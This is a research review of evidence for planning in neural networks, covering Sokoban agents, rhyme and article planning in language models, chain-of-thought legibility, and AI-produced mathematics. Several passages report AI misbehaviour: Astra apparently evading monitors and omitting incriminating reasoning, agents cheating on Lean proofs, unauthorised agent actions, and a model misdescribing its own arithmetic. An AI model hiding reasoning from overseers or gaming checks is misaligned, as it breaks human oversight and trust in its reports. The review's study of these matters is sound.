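Experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban give stronger evidence that networks can learn to plan without imitating a search program. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

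In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to get more reward from its actions. The agent gained points for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and lost a little for each step. It had no model of the game to simulate and no example solutions. The best all-round network ran its three layers three times before each step and carried its activations over to the next step.

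This agent solved 99% of new levels after a billion steps of training. Three rival designs with some form of built-in planning solved between 56% and 84%. The agent could also handle seven boxes after training on four, losing only about 3.5% of its performance. Guez and colleagues then made trained agents wait up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute before the first move. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels they solved by about 5%. The wait shouldn't help an agent that only maps each board position to a fixed move, because the board stays the same.

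Guez and colleagues defined planning by these effects rather than by any internal mechanism. They asked whether it would make sense to deny that a network plans if it imitates a planner almost perfectly. Perhaps it wouldn't for someone who cares only about what the network achieves in the game, but it might for someone who wants to predict what the network will do on a new task, where a planner and a good set of rules of thumb could behave very differently.

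Explicit search also solved more of the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes of computing, while a hand-written tree search guided by a small learned network solved 94% but took ten hours.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent of the same design. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, from which direction the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activations were much more accurate than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of this information. For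 each square, a probe needed only the 32 numbers that one layer stored there.

Bush and colleagues marked these predictions on the board as arrows, which let them watch plans form. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time, until they joined. Sometimes a chain followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and a longer route then replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the arrows predicted what it later did more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the time the probes began to detect clear plans.

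They then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern of activity for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction of travel to the start of the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they edited. Similar edits made it push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of trials. Adding random patterns of the same size worked in at most about 34% of trials on average. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan that the probes decode. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which the agent replaced a bad plan with a better one.

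### How the Sokoban network builds a path

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another agent of this design on harder levels. Their probe predicted the directions of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the plan for a box, the box went the way they chose about half the time, and the success rate was 82.5% if they tried all three other directions and counted any that worked. Many edits failed because the agent would not make pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed and followed a better one.

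Yudkowsky and Soares worry about planners that work around interference, and this recovery is a small version of that. But the network may have recovered simply because Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations for only one square at a time, so the rest of the network still held the original plan and could restore it.

The researchers also found that the agent often walks in circles before it pushes anything, even though it loses points for every step. Its plan changes 60% faster while it circles than at other times. When they trained an agent with a smaller penalty for standing still, it spent more of this time standing still, and the total time was about the same. The agent seems to have learned in training to circle because this gives it more time to compute, and rushing the first push can ruin a level.

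Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores 96 numbers for each square, and each of the 96 forms a map of the whole board. The researchers found that 59 of these maps record the plan, and called them path channels. One, for example, has high values on squares where a box will later move right. When the researchers wiped the memory of all 59 before each step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5%.

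Small grids of weights extend the paths. Suppose a corridor has seven squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. The network first marks "right" on squares 1 and 6, where the plan must start and end. One set of weights then copies the mark on square 1 forward to square 2, while another copies the mark on square 6 backward to square 5. The next round marks squares 3 and 4, which completes the path. Extending the path only from the box would take five rounds instead of two.

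Other weights let a path turn, but they are weaker, so paths run straight unless something stops them. Walls produce negative values, which the extension weights carry back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can take over. Where two paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Researchers can use this explanation to predict the effects of changing the network. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the extension weights 1.4 times as strong, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 grids solved a 40-by-40 level.

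The extension weights encode where a box ends up after each push, which is part of a world model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a capable enough agent's behaviour would reveal such knowledge. In this network, researchers can also locate that knowledge in the weights and see that the agent uses it to plan.

It is less clear whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues thought its method strongly resembled a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues, in the 2024 study, concluded with low confidence that it does not search in the strict sense, because they could not find a score for each candidate plan. The agent also didn't benefit more from extra time on levels where a standard search program has to examine more positions. The mechanism found in 2025 seems only partly like search. It generates pieces of rival paths and keeps those with stronger activity,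 but the strength of that activity isn't obviously a prediction of how well a plan will turn out.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that learned optimisers are dangerous when they have the wrong objective. The Sokoban network bears on this argument because it evidently plans well without a separate objective that researchers could read off or that could turn out to be wrong. It marks the target squares, which is the nearest thing to an objective that anyone has found in it. A planner that had to handle many different goals might need a separate objective.

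### What games leave out

The Sokoban results support the prediction by Hubinger and colleagues that varied environments favour networks that work out what to do as they act. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agents on 900,000 levels, too many for an agent to store a separate list of moves for each. But the designers made planning easier to learn than it might be elsewhere. They gave the network a memory laid out like the board and ran the same weights several times per step, which suits a method that extends paths square by square. When Guez and colleagues replaced this memory with one that had no spatial layout, the agent solved only 74% of levels.

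Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary network without this kind of memory and in an agent that played a simple version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a general environment.

The agents cope well with some kinds of novelty. In one test, Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear during a level, and the agent revised its plan. But boxes still moved in the same way, and the extension weights depend on that. If boxes began to slide until they hit something, the weights would predict the wrong squares, and the agent has no evident way to detect and correct the error. A researcher who gets a surprising experimental result has to revise their knowledge of how things behave, and perhaps invent a new concept to explain the result. Cruz proposed testing chess networks under slightly altered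 rules, which would at least show how closely their look-ahead depends on the rules they trained on.

The whole problem is also visible on the board from the start, and the designers chose which actions are available. The Sokoban agent has four actions, all steps on the grid. It can't ask for information, write a program or influence the person running it, so its plans can't include those actions. Ngo pointed out in 2022 that skill at chess is little evidence of how an AI would act in the wider world, and finding that some of this skill involves planning doesn't change that.

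## Planning inside language models and in their written reasoning, 2022–2026

A language model has far more options than a Sokoban agent because it can write anything from a poem to a computer program. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read the planning a model does there, but not the planning it does within a single forward pass. Developers who want to check a model's plans therefore need to know how much of the planning happens in the text.

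### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning a word only if the planned word influences what the model writes just before it. They therefore tested models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". English uses "a" much more often than "an", so a model that ignores the coming noun will usually do best by writing "a". To write "an" reliably, a model needs some information about the noun one word before writing it.

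They gave such sentences to five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. All five wrote "a" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest never wrote "an". The model with 4 billion weights did better and the one with 8 billion better still, but only the largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. In a similar test about dogs, models with fewer than 14 billion weights could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so failing to work out what comes next doesn't explain the errors.

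Hanna and Ameisen then looked inside the models with transcoders, auxiliary networks that describe part of a model's activity as a list of features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept and only a few are active at once. In the largest model, features for "accountant" are active before the model writes "an" or "accountant". They activate other features that make the model more likely to choose "an" as the article.

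Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model less likely to write "an". Zeroing the features for nouns that take "a" made almost no difference, presumably because the model writes "a" by default. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the relevant features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Multiplying random features didn't help. The mid-sized models therefore seem to have the same mechanism in a weaker form, and far fewer of these features are active when the models fail.

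One simpler explanation is that "accountant" directly favours "an" because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding the others fixed, so that any effect had to be direct. The boost then hurt as often as it helped. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would involve no planning. Hanna and Ameisen think this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog", where the larger models also plan.

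This is good evidence of planning, but only one word ahead, and the model doesn't have to compare "accountant" with any alternative. Hanna and Ameisen also found separate mechanisms for articles and rhymes, and suggest that models first learn to plan on tasks that are common in training and affect the loss most. At least in models of this size, planning looks more like a set of separate mechanisms than one general skill that applies to any goal.

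### Planned rhymes

A rhyming couplet requires a longer plan, because the second line has to make sense and end on the right sound. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then look for a rhyme.

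When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped cause the model to write "like" earlier in the line, so the planned word influenced the words before it. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about boxes of books, adding "green" produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

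Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore meets both parts of Hanna and Ameisen's definition. It also represents two candidate endings at once, which is a little closer to search, though the experiments don't show that it predicts how good each line would be. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some of the features. They say the method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so their examples come from the cases where it worked.

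Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when they gave 985 first lines to the Qwen-3 models. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it usually wrote most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme, then drew the sound it needed from the first line near the end. When the researchers replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. In a few poems, the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase, such as when it represented "night" before writing "in the night".

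In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. They trained probes to predict the second rhyming word from a model's activity at the line break. In the largest model of each family, this activity clearly signalled the word, although it was still about eight tokens away. In ordinary prose, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency.

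Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of trials in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which changed their rhyme only when the researchers replaced the activity at the last word of the first line. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had proposed simpler tests for planning in rhymes and question answering. They also found that most open models with up to 30 billion weights rely on that last word.

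The Llama model is much larger than Gemma, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. In Gemma, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information to the line break, so a fairly small difference in what a network learned may determine whether it prepares early. These results come from only five pairs of couplets, and the rate varied a lot between pairs. The test measures where the model gets its rhyme from, not whether it writes the rest of the line to suit a chosen word. Llama could still be planning the line from another position.

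### Why decoding a word is not enough

The Llama and Qwen results show why a probe can't establish planning by itself. Suppose a first line ends in "fright" and the model usually rhymes it with "night". At the line break, the network's activations contain some information copied from "fright". A probe can learn that "fright" tends to precede "night" and predict the rhyme correctly, even if the model hasn't yet selected "night" and never uses the copied information.

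In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) use a weaker definition of planning, under which a model plans if someone can decode information about its future text from its activity. They took the activity of a small Llama model at a paragraph break and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph. Their reconstructions resembled the real paragraph about as closely as text from a model that had seen only the paragraph's first five tokens. They acknowledge that a powerful enough decoder might infer a plan that isn't there, and that failing to decode a plan doesn't prove there is none.

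Other experiments by Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that these models don't look far ahead. A linear decoder given the activity at the start of an answer could recover the whole answer's general subject, but few of its details. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the next paragraph's topic was weak until the model reached the paragraph break. The researchers call the model "relatively myopic", meaning that it mostly represents the paragraph it is writing.

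By 2026 most of these models were small or old, and newer training may encourage more planning. A model learning to predict human text always receives the correct preceding words, so one that fails to predict "an" is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model often has to continue from its own text, so a bad start can spoil the rest. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this creates more pressure to plan. They also expect larger models to plan more reliably, which would make their results a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

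### How much reasoning fits between two tokens

A forward pass allows only a limited chain of calculations, so any longer chain has to pass through written text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and find the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. They count only the operations between pieces of text that people can read.

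Their upper bound is 11,662 operations in a row for Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights and 4,490 for the version with 1 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many weights, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high because much of its extra size lets it do more operations at once. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations to the larger model's bound. The number of useful reasoning steps is presumably far smaller, because a single step can take many additions and multiplications.

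Models do make some inferences without writing them down. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Before writing anything, the model inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". A plan that needs hundreds of such inferences in sequence should be much harder to complete without writing, unless the model has learned a shortcut in training.

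### The dispute about puzzles

Early tests suggested that language models couldn't plan even when they wrote out their steps. From 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group tested them on classic planning problems, many about moving blocks. The group argued that the models retrieved rough matches from their training data and couldn't simulate how an action changes a situation. In 2024 the group still held that language models could help a planning program but not produce correct plans by themselves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched LAMA, an established planning program, on standard tests. Leading models in the 2025 study solved problems with up to 477 blocks, and some of their valid plans were 1,194 steps long.

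Another dispute began in 2025 with "The Illusion of Thinking", by Shojaee and colleagues. They gave models puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. On puzzles of medium difficulty, models that wrote out their reasoning did better than similar models that didn't, but on hard ones both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they had room for more. Giving them a correct algorithm didn't help much.

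In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) praised the study's design but blamed the models' failures on its restrictions. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes 8,191 moves. At about eight tokens per move, the full solution needs about 65,500 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. Even a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would complete the solution without error only 44% of the time.

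This explains failure at 13 disks, but *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates falling to nearly zero with eight disks or fewer. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,000 tokens at Khan's rate, well within the limit. A model with 99.99% accuracy per move would solve the eight-disk puzzle 97% of the time, but one with 99% accuracy would solve it only about 8% of the time. A fairly ordinary error rate can therefore explain the collapse, whether or not the model understands the method.

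Su and colleagues also let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time and see the result, so neither model had to keep track of the disks. Both then failed on even easier puzzles. They often returned to an earlier position and repeated the same moves, even though they could see their full history. One would expect this of a reflex-like policy that has learned the wrong response to some position. But the researchers ran each test only once, on one puzzle, and seem to have used versions of the models without extended reasoning.

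Khan and colleagues got very different results when they let models run code. In their puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat. Without code, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini sometimes declared solvable versions impossible. When it could run code, it tried a plan for 20 pairs and a four-person boat, found that the plan failed, and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, ran a flawed plan and didn't notice the flaw. On smaller versions, both models usually wrote a program that checked every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on.

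That program performs explicit search, whatever happens inside the network that writes it. Even a model that can't search well internally or in text can have a computer do it, provided the model can describe the problem correctly. This gives some support to the paperclip story, in which a text predictor without goals writes a program that then acts. Developers can also conclude less from testing the network alone, because the whole system may plan much better than its language model does.

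### What Gemini does with blocks

In Blocksworld, the planner rearranges towers of numbered blocks and can lift only the top block of a tower. Bohnet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the rules, one solved example and a scrambled list of which block sat on which. In one of the easier problems, there were 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. Block 3 had seven blocks above it, and block 16 had three. Moving each of these ten blocks to the table takes two actions, and moving block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions.

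Gemini solved some problems that required a tower of over 100 specified blocks. LAMA began to fail, or to produce needlessly long plans, at around 25 blocks. A second program, which guarantees the shortest plan whenever it finishes, solved none of the problems within a minute. Bohnet and colleagues write that Gemini's successful plans stayed at the shortest possible length, but this is hard to reconcile with their overall figures for these problems, in which Gemini produced a working plan for about 58% and a shortest plan for only 21%.

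The researchers also disguised the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini still solved many of them, though it failed intermittently from about 90 target blocks and consistently after 150. It therefore can't have relied only on memorised advice about stacking blocks. This is fairly strong evidence against the earlier view that language models can't simulate the effects of their actions.

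But it isn't strong evidence that Gemini searches. In successful attempts, Gemini wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 for the 22-action problem. A program that compares plans usually needs more work per action as problems grow, because it has many more combinations to consider. Gemini's steady rate suggests a fixed procedure of finding a target block, listing the blocks above it, moving them to the table and going on to the next target. Google's published summaries of Gemini's reasoning describe this procedure. Bohnet and colleagues call it a search algorithm, and it does look through the list for the right blocks, but it needn't compare plans.

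The procedure works because the puzzles have a regular structure that lets a simple rule supply the plans. LAMA did badly because it had to search for them. When the researchers put two target blocks in each tower, the rule no longer always gave the shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its working plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. A model can thus write a correct plan hundreds of steps long with little or no comparison of outcomes.

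### Reasoning switched on and off

The clearest way to measure what written reasoning contributes is to test models with and without it. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine leading models, some trained to reason at length, on tasks that could benefit from working step by step, including mathematics, calendar planning and navigation. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 13 hybrid models, which can answer with or without written reasoning, and found a more uneven pattern.

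| Test | What written reasoning changed |
|---|---|
| Easy puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking" | Often nothing, and sometimes models did better without it |
| Medium puzzles in the same study | A clear improvement, which grew with difficulty |
| Hard puzzles in the same study | Nothing, since every model failed |
| Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks, tested by Su and colleagues | More success, followed by the same collapse |
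| Keeping track of a changing state, in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* | An improvement in 12 of 13 models |
| Exact counting, in the same study | No improvement in the median model |

The 2026 study suggests that writing helps when a model can put the current state of the task into words, as someone following the cup game can write down which cup hides the pea. A model that never writes the state down has to track it internally, and may fail at a length well short of the amount of text it can take in. The study found no instruction that raised the length at which models failed.

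Models that counted better without writing also tended to complete longer tasks, as measured by METR, an organisation that gauges the length of a task by how long it takes a person. That is surprising, because agents doing long tasks can take notes. Perhaps a long task depends on many small facts that an agent does not write down. But the researchers found the relationship by screening for one, in only 24 models, so it may not hold up. If it does, written reasoning extends what a model can do but does not fully replace its internal computation.

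### A dial for thinking

In 2021 Yudkowsky contrasted GPT-3 with programs such as AlphaZero, which play better when they have more computing power to search with. He said GPT-3 had no comparable way to improve by using more computing power. One reader of the transcript disagreed that GPT-3's capabilities were fixed once training ended. In a later talk in the series, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3's success with shallow patterns was evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence for a similar view.

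Developers can adjust how much a reasoning model writes before it answers. Yudkowsky had forecast that adding layers to a GPT-like network would not be enough for AGI. The success of reasoning models doesn't refute this, since developers also added training in written reasoning and much more computation at run time. They added something he had said was missing, which even counts slightly in his favour. But the new ability came from further training of the same general kind of network, so it also fits Ngo's idea of a continuous path from memorised patterns to general intelligence.

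A language model can use extra tokens to compare options in text, but it can also use them to keep track of blocks, check its arithmetic or repeat itself. Letting it use more tokens therefore doesn't necessarily make it search the way AlphaZero does. Extra tokens don't guarantee a solution either, as Gemini's failed attempts at Blocksworld were often among its longest.

Yudkowsky also expected fewer than five years to pass between roughly human-level AGI and an AI that destroys the world if someone turns it up. Reasoning models make the idea of turning up a finished model more concrete, because they can be set to reason for longer. This is a separate matter from how much the extra reasoning raises a model's general ability and what the model then does with that ability. Turning up a reasoning model also has a safety advantage over turning up AlphaZero, Yudkowsky's example, because it produces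 more text that people can read rather than a larger tree of positions and numbers.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Models' written reasoning is readable mainly because they learn to write by imitating people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that training for correct answers instead rewards whatever text helps the model solve problems. In early 2026, they thought imitation training still had more influence, but that this could change if developers did much more training for correct answers.

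A readable explanation may also be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of features represented the approximate sum, near 92, while another represented its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It gave this explanation after it had answered. A chain of thought may be more accurate when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer.

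Developers can also change the network so that it needs fewer written steps. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, September 2026) reported that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers. A loop feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block without writing any text in between. If a 60-layer network runs 20 of its layers four times, the longest path through it contains 120 layers, with no added weights. Looping saves computing power, but it also gives the model more room to reason between tokens.

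Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such changes to the network. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was better behaved than Sol overall. The company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the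 risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit Brown-Cohen and colleagues' argument, since a model that needs the text to reason can't leave its reasoning out of it.

OpenAI doesn't attribute the change to the looped layers. The model could be doing more planning internally, or it could only have become better at selecting what to write. These explanations call for different responses, because limiting loops restricts how much a model can work out internally, but not what it leaves out of its text.

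Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Kahn, wants an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable, with precise technical requirements. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a version of Brown-Cohen's measure that could be part of such a standard. If companies reported it for each new design, outsiders could then see how much reasoning a network can do without writing it down. Testing whether the network uses that capacity to plan would still require experiments like those on rhymes, run on much more capable models.

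## Mathematics, science and alignment research done by AI, 2020–2026

Ngo forecast in 2021 that AIs far from general would become superhuman at proving theorems and at many kinds of scientific research. AI has since produced striking results in both, but its best mathematics in 2026 came from general language models. How well these results support his forecast depends on how narrow each system was, where any search took place and what people had to supply.

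### A scientific problem solved by prediction

AlphaFold 2 is the clearest case of a narrowly bounded system doing important science. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported that AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best program.

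The network compares a protein's chain with related chains from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues into a shape, then refines it by taking its own result as input. On some difficult proteins, it rearranged whole sections over many layers before settling on an answer. This is a little like search, but the network was only adjusting a shape, and its training didn't reward it for what anyone did with the prediction.

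For AlphaFold 2, people supplied the question, a network design suited to three-dimensional geometry, and well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. With that many solved examples, a predictor with no goals solved a problem scientists had worked on for about fifty years. Alignment researchers have far fewer solved examples, and none of aligning an AI more capable than people.

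Biologists have since gone from predicting the shapes of proteins to designing new ones. In a method that Watson and colleagues published in 2023, one network proposes the shape of a new protein, another proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into it, and AlphaFold 2 predicts whether they will. People then test the best candidates in a laboratory. This is explicit search built from narrow parts, none of which needs any information about people. It supports Ngo's idea that narrow systems can do some engineering. However, a person still decides what the protein is for, and a single protein is far simpler than the self-copying machines Yudkowsky had in mind.

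### From proof search to language models

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025), is close to the limited theorem prover that Yudkowsky imagined in 2021. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A network suggests possible next steps, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and a tree search like AlphaZero's selects which partial proofs to extend. The network then trains on the proofs that succeed.

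AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total.

A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit, without a formal checker. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the blog post *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, called its system an "experimental reasoning LLM" (large language model). Google DeepMind said its model explored several possible solutions in parallel before giving an answer,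 so the model still compared some alternatives, but in its own reasoning instead of through a search program written for proofs.

The shift from narrow systems to general language models makes it harder to limit what the systems can do. AlphaProof can output only Lean, while a language model that proves theorems can also write software and advise people. Such general models have taken unauthorised actions when developers ran them as agents. But developers may have moved away from the narrow design before exhausting its potential, since far more mathematics is written in English than in Lean, and a company can also sell a general model for other work.

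### Hundreds of claimed theorems

A proof in ordinary language can look convincing and still be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and researchers sometimes prompted the model as it worked. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five of the proofs were probably right, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

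That August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each of which settled a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, and people worked with the model to turn them into manuscripts. OpenAI estimated, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that finding all ten arguments would cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices.

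Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that the main step in one result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The article attributed such successes to superhuman patience in fitting pieces together rather than any profound leap, but a coauthor of the 2019 paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". This looks like the "miracle" Yudkowsky had considered plausible for nanotechnology, in which a network gets very far by combining shallow patterns. At least in mathematics, that approach can solve problems that experts had left open.

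On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from a single fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. The exceptions included a claim about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann Hypothesis.

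It is hard to tell how much searching the model did, because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, did not release the prompts. OpenAI also did some of the selection itself, publishing only the results it judged significant. It is also uncertain who posed the problems. Some were so specific that mathematicians suspected the model had come up with them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this.

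Doubts are greatest about results without a Lean proof. About 42% of the main results had one. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the proofs to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

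Lean removes most of the need to trust the prover, which matters because AIs sometimes cheat. When DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures stated in Lean, 14% cheated after being told not to, according to The Next Web. But somebody still has to check that the Lean code proves the theorem people care about. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof didn't match the argument in the paper, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen thought the code probably did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

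On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more major results. It released the model's proofs of two of them. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, while five physicists decided what to do with it. The physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, so AI can evidently now write proofs faster than people can read them.

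These results largely confirm Ngo's forecast about theorem-proving, though the systems are less narrow than he expected. They also make it easier to consider Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act consisting only of theorems, since we may no longer lack a capable enough theorem prover. But nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop others from building a dangerous AI.

### Alignment research with a score

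Science requires more of an AI than theorem-proving does, because the AI has to model the world, choose experiments and produce results that people can judge. Leike had proposed starting with an AI just capable enough to speed up alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study for Anthropic. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train a small open model not to show it.

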